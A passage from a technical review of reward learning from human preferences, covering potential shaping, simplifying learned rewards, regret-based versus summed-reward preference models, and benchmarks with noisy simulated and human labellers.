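Reaching the goal now gives no reward, and the agent receives a small penalty whenever it delays. The rewards in both columns have the same optimal policy. In a larger task, a 10 by 10 grid, the plain reward is simpler. It has only two non-zero entries, with a total size of 2, while the same transformation puts small penalties on hundreds of transitions, with a total size of about 21.

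An agent would probably learn faster from the right-hand column, because it gets feedback at every step. Jenner and Gleave count it as a weakness of their method that two rewards can be equivalent in theory and still lead to different policies in a real training run. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues found the same conflict between readability and learning speed when designing rewards from scratch. They use sparseness as a stand-in for readability, but they note that rewards that speed up learning usually have to be dense.

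### Recovering a known reward from a shaped one

Jenner and Gleave first tried the search on rewards they had built by hand, so they knew the right answer. They used two true rewards in the 10 by 10 grid. Goal has a single goal square, and Path favours a particular diagonal route to that square. They shaped each reward with three potentials in turn: the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical moves), the negative of that distance, and a random number for each square. Their plots show all the rewards at once, with a circle in each square for staying put and four triangles for the moves that leave it.

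The search left the unshaped Goal reward almost unchanged and turned all three shaped versions back into something close to it. The same held for Path, which is a harder test of the sparsity cost because many of its rewards are non-zero. The shaped versions of Path had an even higher sparsity cost, so the search moved back towards the original.

The choice of formula mattered little, though the absolute sparsity cost and the logarithmic smoothness cost did slightly better than their counterparts. On Path, the logarithmic sparsity cost produced a slightly less symmetric picture than the absolute one.

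Mountain car has infinitely many transitions, so no plot can show them all. Jenner and Gleave instead plotted the reward over time along five expert episodes and measured both costs on transitions from the same distribution. They again shaped the true reward in three ways, with a linear potential, its negative and a random potential.

For both linear potentials, the search with logarithmic costs recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant. Giving every state the same potential shifts the reward by a constant, which doesn't change the smoothness cost.

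The random potential was harder to undo. The search made the reward much simpler but didn't fully restore the original, and the absolute costs seemed to do worse than the logarithmic ones.

### Rewards fitted to comparisons

The grid rewards that Jenner and Gleave fitted to simulated comparisons stayed very noisy after the search. The goal square tended to stand out somewhat more than before, but neither version was easy to read.

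The learned reward has 460 separate entries, but the potential used to simplify it has only 100, which helps explain why so much noise survived. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that any reward splits in exactly one way into a part that shaping can remove and a part orthogonal to it. In the grid, the removable part has 100 of the 460 dimensions. If the errors in the entries were independent and equally large on average, the best potential would absorb only 22% of their total squared size. The typical error would shrink by about 12%, which is hard to see in a plot.

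Real errors needn't be independent, and shaping can absorb some patterns much better than others. The zigzag from the five-square row is one that it absorbs well on moves. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, the zigzag adds *c* to the reward for arriving on a white square and −*c* for arriving on a black one. Every move changes colour, so on moves this pattern is pure potential shaping, with Φ equal to *c*/(1 + γ) on white squares and −*c*/(1 + γ) on black ones. A search could therefore clear the pattern from all 360 moves, but with γ at 0.9 an error of 1.05*c* would remain on each of the 100 stays, where the colour doesn't change. The plot would show clean triangles for the moves and speckled circles for the stays. The speckles would be real errors, since a large enough *c* makes the agent stop on a white square and never reach the goal.

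Jenner and Gleave also learned grid rewards from demonstrations, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a policy learns to imitate an expert while a second network, which supplies the reward, learns to distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. These rewards differed from the true ones even more than rewards learned from comparisons did, and the search found no potential that could remove the difference. There is some theoretical reason to expect this, because an expert's behaviour constrains the reward much more weakly than comparisons do.

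In mountain car, they trained two reward models on sampled labels. For the first, the simulated labeller compared segments by the true reward. For the second, they first computed the optimal value function, which gives the best return an agent can expect from each state, and used it to shape the true reward before labelling. They meant this to imitate people, who tend to reward progress as well as success. (It also makes the reward resemble an advantage function, which scores an action by how far it falls short of the best one.)

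Both learned rewards were still noisy after the search, but the curves were considerably simpler. The model trained on shaped labels improved more because its labels had taught it a large potential term, which the search could then remove. The size of the improvement is therefore weak evidence of which model had learned the task better.

The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost on these models. Jenner and Gleave don't explain why, but slow drift in the rewards may be part of the reason. A reward that climbs steadily from 0 to 0.3 over 100 steps adds only 0.3 to the sum of absolute jumps but about 15 to the sum of absolute rewards, so flattening it to 0 lowers the sparsity cost much more than the smoothness cost.

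The logarithmic and absolute versions gave almost identical curves here, although they had differed on the random potential. The scale of the rewards could explain why. In the study's plots, reprinted in Gleave's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), the axes run from −6 to 8 for the hand-made mountain car rewards and from about −0.1 to 0.3 for the learned ones. For a reward of 0.1, log(1 + |*x*|) is 0.095, almost the same as |*x*|, but for a reward of 8 it is only 2.2.

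### Is the remaining noise real error?

Jenner and Gleave infer that the noise in the learned mountain car rewards is probably not just shaping. When they shaped the true reward by hand, their search recovered simple, clean curves, so it should also have removed the noise if that were only shaping. They draw a similar conclusion for the grid, that the models had not simply learned a complicated but valid shaping of the true reward.

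The random potential in mountain car is a problem for this argument. The reward in that test was exactly equivalent to the true one, so a perfect search would have restored the true reward, but some irregularity remained. An imperfect search can therefore leave noise even when the reward has no error. The search undid the two linear potentials exactly, but this is weak evidence about learned rewards, because nothing suggests that a network fitted to comparisons would add a linear potential. The optimal value function, which Jenner and Gleave built into one set of labels, is not linear in mountain car.

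The difference in scale weakens the comparison further. A bump of 0.05 takes up an eighth of the height of a plot that runs from −0.1 to 0.3, but less than half a percent of one that runs from −6 to 8, where nobody would notice it. The hand-made rewards may look clean after the search only because their plots are too coarse to show leftover bumps of the size that matters in the learned rewards.

A deeper difficulty is that the mountain car plots show only an expert's driving. In the three-square row, the walk from A to B to the goal earned 0 and then 0 after the search, because the potential had absorbed the reward for reaching the goal. The same can happen to any reward along an expert's path. Suppose the car responds predictably and the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Set Φ(*s*ₜ) to the discounted sum of the learned rewards that the expert still has to collect from *s*ₜ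 onwards. Then

$$\Phi(s_t) = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) = 0$$

at every step. The whole curve becomes flat, whether the learned reward is right or wrong, and any errors end up in transitions that the expert never makes and the plot never shows.

So shaping can remove the noise in the plotted steps, but a small neural network didn't find a potential that does. Such networks tend to produce functions that vary gently from state to state, so the plots support only the weaker claim that no gently varying potential explains the noise. A flat curve wouldn't have shown that the learned reward was correct either.

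The gridworld gives much better evidence. There the search covers all 460 transitions, including the ones an expert would avoid, so the potential can't hide errors in transitions the search ignores. The search also handled a random potential well in the gridworld. Because Φ is a table, the absolute sparsity cost has no poor local minima that could explain leftover noise. If a fitted gridworld reward is still very noisy after the search, most of the noise is very probably not shaping.

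An error that potential shaping can't remove without changing other rewards could still be harmless. Shaping preserves optimal behavior in any environment, but most users care about a narrower range. For example, suppose an agent two moves from the goal gets a return of 0.9 by walking straight there. If the learned reward for staying put is 0.08 instead of 0, staying forever returns 0.8, so the agent still goes to the goal. If the learned reward is 0.1, staying forever returns 1, so the agent never moves. The two errors would look nearly the same in a plot.

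Jenner and Gleave therefore suggest a larger class of equivalent rewards for users who know something about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* shows that this takes a good deal of knowledge. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that for a user who knows nothing about the environment, shaping is the only addition that is safe for every reward. Jenner and colleagues prove the same for a user who knows that certain transitions are impossible, for example that an agent in a grid can't jump across it. Their proof assumes that the agent might be able to choose between any two squares it can reach in one step. So if the user doesn't know where the walls are, or whether moves sometimes fail, shaping is still the only addition that is safe for every reward. A user who wants a larger class has to know the environment more exactly or accept changes that are safe only for the reward at hand.

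Even where the noise is real error, the study doesn't show what caused it. The paper doesn't report how many comparisons the learner received, how long the segments were or whether training included any regularisation. Random labels, too few labels and changes in the reward that no comparison can detect are all possible causes. The only evidence is plots from two small tasks, with no measure of how noisy each reward was before and after the search. The hand-made rewards in the plots contain shaping but no added noise. A test with a known amount of noise would have shown how much the search removes.

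Jenner and Gleave had the true reward in every experiment, so a more direct check was possible. It would bring the learned and true rewards to the same scale, subtract one from the other, and run the search on the difference. If the learned reward is only a shaped copy of the true one, some potential brings the difference to zero on every transition. Otherwise, the remaining difference is error that shaping can't explain. The EPIC distance uses a similar idea to compare two rewards with a single number, after removing the effects of shaping and scale.

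For a task as small as the grid, *Calculus on MDPs* also removes the need for gradient descent. It defines the divergence of a reward at a state as the total reward on transitions out of that state, minus γ times the total on transitions into it. Each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one member whose divergence is zero everywhere, and this member also has the smallest sum of squares. Finding it for the grid requires solving 100 linear equations. Applying this calculation to the difference between the learned and true rewards would split the error exactly into harmless shaping and a remainder, and the squared sizes of these two parts would add up to the squared size of the error.

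This exact answer is less suitable for showing to a person. The plain Goal reward doesn't have zero divergence, because more reward flows into the goal square than out of it. The member with the smallest sum of squares is therefore a different reward, which spreads the single reward at the goal over many squares, much as the squared penalty spread out the spike in the five-square row.

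## Shaped true rewards and preferences based on regret

For one of their mountain car models, Jenner and Gleave shaped the true reward with the optimal value function before labelling, to imitate people who give credit for progress. A reward model that fits such labels well learns a function that scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one, rather than the original reward. There is some evidence that models learn much the same function from ordinary human preferences.

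### Two models of preference

The usual model assumes that people compare segments by the rewards inside them. It is the Bradley-Terry rule from before, applied to the gap $R(\sigma_1)-R(\sigma_2)$ between the segments' summed true rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* calls a segment's summed reward its partial return and proposes regret as an alternative. Regret is the return that the agent gives up during the segment by not acting optimally. Write $V^*(s)$ for the optimal value of state *s*, the best return an agent can expect from there. If nothing in the environment is random and there is no discounting, a segment that runs from $s_0$ to $s_n$ has

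$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_n)\right]$$

The first term is what the agent could have earned from the start, and the bracket is what it did earn plus what it can still earn. The regret is 0 if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The regret model then favours the segment with less of it:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)]\right)}$$

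The two models predict different preferences even in a simple grid. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the goal, so a square *d* moves from the goal has a value of −*d*. Two agents start three moves from the goal. One takes two steps towards it and the other takes two steps away.

| Segment | Summed reward | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
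| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 | 4 |

The summed-reward model gives each segment a 50% chance of winning. The regret model gives the first a 98% chance.

The regret and summed-reward models sometimes rank two segments in opposite orders. For example, one car might be speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, while another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. Only the second car has incurred a penalty so far, so the summed-reward model ranks the first car's segment higher.

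If outcomes are partly random, regret measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck. In general, a segment's regret is the sum of $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ over its steps, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average therefore has positive regret even when the ticket wins.

### Why the learner recovers an advantage function

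The optimal advantage function is $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every worse one. The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, so the regret model can also take the form

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\sum_{\sigma_1} A^* - \sum_{\sigma_2} A^*\right]\right)}$$

This is the summed-reward formula with advantages in place of rewards. The fitting program searches for one number per step so that the totals predict the labels, and when the labels are based on regret, those numbers are advantages. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that much work on "reward" learning from people may have learned an approximate advantage function instead. Learning this approximation requires a model that can score the same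 kind of move differently in different places. The result also has the usual ambiguities, such as an unknown constant.

Shaping leads to the same function. In a deterministic environment, action *a* always takes the agent from *s* to the same next state *s′*, so $Q^*(s,a) = r + \gamma V^*(s')$. Using the optimal value function as the potential gives

$$r' = r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

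If the next state is random, the shaped reward equals the advantage only on average.

In the three-square row, the equivalent reward with the lowest regularization penalty gave 0 for reaching the goal and small negative rewards for delay. This reward is exactly the optimal advantage function. In the 10 by 10 grid, a learner that fitted regret labels perfectly would likewise assign 0 to reaching the goal and small negative rewards to hundreds of other transitions. Anyone who compared this learned reward with the true reward would wrongly conclude that learning had failed.

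Mountain car is deterministic, so Jenner and Gleave's shaped labels follow the regret model to the extent that their value function was accurate. An optimal driver's actions all have an advantage of 0, so a perfect fit would have appeared in their plots as a flat line even before the search for a simpler reward. The actual line was irregular, which the potential in the labels can't fully explain. The driver may have been less than optimal, the value function inexact or the fit poor.

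Shaping can also make labels noisier. Consider comparisons between single steps in the grid with one goal, with γ at 0.9 and β at 1. Under the true reward, a step into the goal beats a step away from it 73% of the time, while two steps elsewhere are equally likely to win. After shaping, the step into the goal wins only 55% of the time, because the wrong step has an advantage of just −0.19. Near the far corner, a right step beats a wrong one 51% of the time. The shaped labels carry some information everywhere, but most of it is weak unless the labeller uses a larger β.

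### Simulated labellers of both kinds

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compares the two kinds of label in 100 random gridworlds, where a van moves around a map with one destination and various good and bad squares. Each segment consists of three random actions. One labeller judged segments by summed reward and the other by regret, and each was paired with a learner that assumed the same preference model. The table shows in how many grids the resulting policy was near-optimal, meaning it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random play scores about 0 and optimal play 1.

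| Number of labels | Regret labeller and learner | Summed-reward labeller and learner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Regret labels were modestly more useful at every size. The advantage mostly disappeared with segments of 20 steps, perhaps because a longer segment includes more of the consequences of the actions in it. The advantage was largest in grids with gambles. In ten grids where some squares gave a reward of either 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, the regret pairing was near-optimal in all ten and the summed-reward pairing in none.

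These results show how informative each kind of label would be if people followed the matching model exactly. The study also trained each learner on the other labeller's data. Both did worse, but the summed-reward learner did better with regret labels than the regret learner did with summed-reward labels. This favours the simpler summed-reward learner when researchers don't know which model people follow.

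### Using an advantage function as a reward

If the learned advantages are exact, using them as rewards preserves the optimal policies. The best action in every state earns 0, so no policy can earn more than 0 in total, and only optimal policies earn 0. The discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Reinforcement learning also becomes unnecessary, because the agent can take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

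Errors in the learned function change this. In the three-square row, suppose the learner adds 0.15 to every advantage, an error that comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal. At square B, next to the goal, finishing now gives a reward of 0.15. Staying put gives 0.05 per step, or 0.5 in total if the agent stays forever, so an agent that maximises return never finishes. A greedy agent still finishes, because 0.15 is more than 0.05.

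Knox and colleagues trace such failures to loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. Without discounting, an agent can repeat a loop with a positive total reward forever and has no reason to finish. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent always ends the episode, even where the true reward favours continuing.

They tested this prediction on 90 grids of at most ten squares, using 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated regret labels, with and without noise, and segments of one or two steps. In 1,005 of the 1,080 runs, an agent that used the learned function as a reward scored the same as a greedy one. In 73 of the other 75, the loop totals correctly predicted which agent would do better. The prediction came from studying the same 90 grids, so this is not an independent test, but the reasoning about loops holds in any undiscounted task.

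Segments that end early also help here if the learner fixes the reward at 0 after the episode ends. In 30 larger grids, this moved the best learned value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. It also assumes that the labeller places no value on the time after the end, which may be false if finishing early frees a robot for other work.

The learned advantages sped up training. In 100 grids, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, needed less experience with advantages fitted to 100,000 noiseless labels than with the true reward, and even less with exact advantages. Knox and colleagues had tuned the algorithm's settings on ten of the learned functions, which may have exaggerated the difference.

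### Which model people follow

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* studied how people choose by recruiting participants online and teaching them the delivery game. The van earns 50 dollars at its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and pays a dollar or two for most moves. Excluding people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep left 1,812 preferences from 50 of the original 143 participants.

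The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.573, compared with 0.620 for summed reward and 0.693 for guessing. The difference is small, since these losses correspond to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of 56%, 54% and 50%. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, which made the choices harder to predict.

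A more flexible model, which weighted the parts of regret separately, reached 0.548. Relative to a weight of 1 on summed reward, its weights were 0.94 on the value of the final state and −0.53 on the value of the starting state. The regret model would require 1 and −1, and the summed-reward model 0 and 0. People therefore cared almost as much about the value of a segment's final state as about its summed reward, but they corrected for the value of its starting state only about half as much as the regret model requires.

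Both learners found near-optimal policies from the full data set, and the regret learner did so more often from small subsets. But the summed-reward learner needed pairs in which a segment ended early. Without them, its policy scored −12.7, far worse than random play, while the regret learner's scored 0.999. The likely cause is again the undetectable constant, which can make the learned reward for driving forever higher than for reaching the destination.

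### Changing how people answer

Researchers can encourage people to follow the model that the learner assumes, instead of changing that model to suit people. The 2026 version of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests several ways to do this in similar grid games. Participants know the reward function throughout, so the aim is to change how they apply it.

In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed each segment's summed reward or its regret. Calculating these values requires the true reward, so this experiment only shows what is possible. In the second, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. In the third, people trained on the delivery game and were then tested on a spaceship game with different rewards. The last experiment changed only the question. The control group was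 asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of choices that a noiseless version of each model predicts correctly, first for the control group and then for the group steered towards that model.

| Intervention | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
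| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Steering people towards summed reward worked every time. Steering them towards regret had less effect, partly because the control groups were already closer to it. Participants trained on regret rated their agreement with their rule at 6.3 out of 7, against 4.2 for those trained on summed reward. However, those who had to carry regret over to the spaceship game found it harder to concentrate. The practical experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the significance tests treated several hundred choices as independent, so the tests probably overstate how certain the effects are.

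Learned rewards were usually better when people's labels agreed more closely with the preference model the learner assumed. However, the summed-reward learner often produced poor policies from the labels of people trained to compare summed rewards, even though it assumes people choose this way. It did well on labels from people trained to use regret. Most segments came from random actions, and few pairs contained the early endings needed to determine the constant. Adding 50 simulated comparisons with early endings improved the results. The success with regret labels fits the advantage result only loosely, because the learned reward depended on a few features of each square and couldn't represent a full advantage function.

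### Is human feedback better shaped than a sparse reward?

Two results support Jenner and Gleave's assumption about progress. People put weight on the final state, and regret fitted the control groups' choices better than summed reward did in all four experiments in the table. But the delivery game penalizes nearly every move, so its true reward isn't sparse, and participants had just learned its exact rewards. Neither study shows how people judge progress in a task with a single distant reward.

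People will also misjudge progress in harder tasks, but this need not mislead an agent that plans ahead. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and an agent stands two moves from the goal, beside a dead end. The dead end is three moves from the goal, but the labeller thinks it is as good as the goal itself. Entering it then appears to have an advantage of +1, and leaving it an advantage of −3. The round trip still totals −2, the true reward for two moves, because the labeller's mistaken values act as a potential and cancel. An agent that maximises total reward therefore goes straight to the goal. A greedy agent enters the dead end, so acting greedily on learned advantages is safe only if the labeller's sense of progress is roughly right.

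The half-weight on the starting state is more worrying. With the weights above, a person's score for a segment is its summed reward, plus 0.94 times the gain in value, plus 0.41 times the value of the starting state. The gain in value is potential shaping, but the starting-state term isn't. A reward model can only approximate that term, most likely by adding a small bonus for each step spent in a good position. Like the bicycle's bonus for moves in the right direction, this could teach an agent to linger near the goal instead of reaching it. If people compare segments that begin in the same state, the term doesn't affect their labels, because it is equal for both segments.

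## Robot and Atari benchmarks: perfect, flawed and human labels

Simulated robots and video games have too many states to plot the whole recovered reward, so researchers usually judge it by the true return of an agent trained on it.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, they compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels. Compared with agents trained on the true reward, agents did nearly as well with 700 oracle labels, though training was less stable, and slightly better with 1,400. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

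Human labels were usually a little less useful than oracle labels. On the robot tasks, a human label was between half as useful as an oracle label and equally useful. In the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. In Q*bert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

Human labels did better than oracle labels in two tasks, Ant and Enduro. In Ant, which uses a four-legged robot, the instructions told people to prefer clips of the robot standing upright. The true reward included a similar bonus, but it helped less. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that acts at random seldom passes another car, so the true reward gives an oracle little basis for choosing between clips. People gave credit for getting closer to passing. Enduro is better evidence than the delivery game that people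 reward progress when the true reward is rare. But each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results are averages of three or five runs.

In games with sparse rewards, both clips in a pair often earned nothing, so the oracle labelled them "equal". Christiano and colleagues found these labels informative as long as they weren't too common. The loss on an "equal" label is lowest when the model predicts the same total reward for both clips, so even one such label pulls the two predictions together.

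### How the 2017 method regularised the reward

The recovered reward was the average output of an ensemble of three networks. Each network trained on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the full set. Such a sample misses about 37% of the labels, and the method held out the same share to validate each network. It put the three outputs on the same scale before averaging them so that no network dominated.

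If the networks' errors are independent, averaging three networks shrinks the typical error to 58% of its size. The zigzag in the five-square row is partly this kind of error, because its size depends on each network's initial weights. Averaging reduces the effect of wrong labels less, because each label appears in about 63% of the draws, so most wrong labels affect at least two of the three networks in the same direction.

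Training also penalised the sum of each network's squared weights. The program adjusted this penalty during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising individual labels and needs a stronger penalty, while a ratio near 1 suggests that it could fit the labels more closely. The Atari networks also used dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

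The method also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability is therefore 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry probability, plus 0.05. It stays between 5% and 95%, so no single label can add more than 3.0 to the loss. If the model puts one segment ahead by 5 and the label favours the other, the label pushes the gap down about nine times as hard under the plain Bradley-Terry model as under this formula. The formula limits the effect of careless errors, but it doesn't stop rewards from growing when every label is correct.

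Finally, the program scaled the rewards to a fixed standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. This keeps the learning algorithm stable, but it can make noise look larger. If the true reward is 1 on one step in 100 and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is only about 0.1. Independent noise with the same standard deviation on every step would account for half the variance of the scaled reward.

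None of these measures directly penalises non-zero rewards or jumps between neighbouring steps. The weight penalty and dropout tend to favour functions that give similar rewards to similar inputs, which makes the reward smooth over time only if successive inputs are similar.

### What happened without them

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using 700 oracle labels on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari. Gathering all the labels at the start caused the most striking failures, such as the endless Pong rallies. Other changes had mixed effects. For example, choosing pairs at random worked better in some tasks than the usual method of choosing the pairs on which the three networks disagree most.

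Comparing single steps instead of segments made the robot results much worse for the same number of labels. With few labels, the amount of information in each one matters more than what unlimited labels could determine, and a noiseless comparison of two single steps reveals only which step is better. This explains the apparent conflict with the five-square example, where longer segments left the reward less determined.

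In another test, the networks learned from the exact total reward of each segment instead of from comparisons. This worked much worse on the robots, although the totals contain more information. The researchers attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes the totals hard to predict. In Atari, where they clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, neither kind of data was consistently better.

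These tests don't isolate the effect of regularisation very well. The run without a weight penalty still used dropout. The run without an ensemble also had to choose its pairs at random, because the usual selection method compares predictions from several networks. No run removed the 10% assumption or the scaling. The tests measured only true returns, so we can't tell from them whether any of these techniques made the recovered reward smoother.

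### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref to test how well learning methods work with imperfect labels. It has two walking tasks, one for a two-legged robot and one for a four-legged robot, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Each of its flawed labellers differs from the oracle in one way.

| Labeller | How it differs from the oracle |
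|---|---|
| Stochastic | Samples Bradley-Terry labels with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards a pair if both segments have a low total |
| Equal | Calls segments with similar totals equal |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one after it |

For Skip and Equal, the threshold is a tenth of the current agent's average return over the length of a segment, so it rises as the agent improves. The Myopic labeller gives the last seven steps of a 50-step segment more than half the total weight.

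Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before any labels arrive and recalculates the rewards of old experience whenever the reward model changes. It did better in most tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal labellers, but often did poorly with the Stochastic and Mistake labellers. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, which has to pick a winner even when the difference is tiny. Choosing pairs by the networks' uncertainty led to more ties but still to higher returns.

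The Stochastic labeller errs mostly on close pairs, while the Mistake labeller errs as often on easy pairs as on close ones. If one 50-step segment earns 0.1 more per step than another, the totals differ by 5, and the Stochastic labeller gets the pair right 99.3% of the time. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes the Mistake labeller's errors as labels that no reward function can explain. A flexible network can fit any single wrong label, so the description is true only of the labels' long-run frequencies. Suppose the Mistake labeller prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each reward gap must be 2.2, so A should beat C 99% of the time. The Mistake labeller prefers A to C only 90% of the time, so no reward function fits all three frequencies.

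Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the damage with label smoothing, which replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, but the gains were marginal. They present this as the approach of Christiano and colleagues, but the two formulas work differently. With perfect labels, the smoothed loss is lowest when the two segments' predicted rewards differ by 2.9, so smoothing stops rewards from growing. But if 10% of labels are wrong, it mainly shrinks the best gap from 2.2 to 1.8 for right and wrong labels alike, which does little to change how the segments rank.

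### Errors that depend on the behaviour

People probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests several such patterns on *RIME* (2024), a learning method designed to filter out bad labels. *RIME* compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels that are close to it, and reverses those that strongly contradict it.

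The table shows the final true return of agents trained with *RIME*, averaged over five runs, when 10% or 30% of labels are wrong.

| Pairs with wrong labels | Half-cheetah, 10% | Half-cheetah, 30% | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 652 | 473 | 848 | 363 |
| Similar segments | 585 | 381 | 777 | 517 |
| Different amounts of joint force | 642 | 440 | 905 | 625 |
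| Reward model is least certain | 550 | 182 | 918 | 498 |
| Similar segments and uncertain model | 562 | 295 | 762 | 369 |

On Half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, errors on uncertain pairs do the most damage at both error rates. When 40% of the labels are wrong, these errors cut the return to 2, compared with 309 for random errors. The likely reason is that correct and wrong labels have similar losses on uncertain pairs, so the filter can't tell them apart. If the model gives a segment a 95% chance of winning, the correct label has a loss of 0.05 and the wrong one a loss of 3.0. If the model gives it a 52% chance, the losses are 0.65 and 0.73.

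On Walker, though, the same errors do less damage than random ones at both rates in the table. Across three robots and eight error patterns, patterned errors led to a lower return than random errors in 83% of comparisons when 10% of labels were wrong, 46% when 20% were wrong, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Many differences could be due to chance, since the standard deviations between runs in the table range from 65 to 228. The researchers also tuned one of the mixed patterns separately for each robot and error rate, which probably exaggerates its effect.

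The paper's abstract misleadingly reports that methods with no filter can beat *RIME* in most settings. *RIME* did not come first among four methods in 94% of settings on Half-cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on the four-legged robot, but four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time. *RIME* had a higher average return than PEBBLE in 54 of the 84 settings with patterned errors. Half-cheetah was the only task where it lost to PEBBLE more often than it won, with the higher return in 10 of 28 settings.

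Some wrong labels do very little harm. A small vision-language model that judged pairs of images from a pole-balancing task got 46% of the labels wrong, almost as many as if it had guessed. The agent trained with those labels still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong label barely changes the reward. The result was reversed for a larger model with only 7% errors, where the return was −158, compared with −22 for random errors, but the researchers ran the larger models only once each.

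If researchers know which pairs a labeller is likely to get wrong, they can discard those labels. In tests on Walker where the errors fell on similar segments, this did better than *RIME* alone when the error rate was also known. At error rates of 30% and 40%, even keeping only the half of the labels least likely to be wrong helped. With human labellers, researchers would first have to find out the pattern of errors.

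*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* addresses labellers who are consistently unreliable. It gives each labeller a trust value that replaces β in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training moves this value above 0 for a reliable labeller, towards 0 for one who guesses, and below 0 for one who usually picks the worse segment. A negative value reverses the labeller's preferences, which makes them useful. If most labellers pick the worse segment, the method can learn a reversed reward. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, it learned the correct direction about 99% of the time, and on four robot tasks it outperformed PEBBLE and *RIME*. But a single trust value can't correct a labeller who is reliable on easy pairs and wrong on close ones.

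### Human against simulated labels

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple, 2024) compared oracle labels with crowd judgements for training the two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. Each of the ten rounds supplied 100 training labels, and the last round came at step 190,000 of 500,000.

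The table gives true returns as a share of what an agent trained on the true reward earned at the same stage. For the first-round figures, the researchers trained agents for 20,000 steps on rewards fitted to one round of labels, with people and the oracle judging the same pairs.

| Task | First round, human | First round, oracle | After last round, human | After last round, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
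| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels did better than oracle labels in the first round but worse after the last. The score of 1.01 means only that the agent did as well as another beginner, not that it could run. The early advantage of human labels is less certain than their later disadvantage, because the first-round figures have no error ranges and the human and oracle averages differed by at most 0.02 over the first 190,000 steps of the full training runs.

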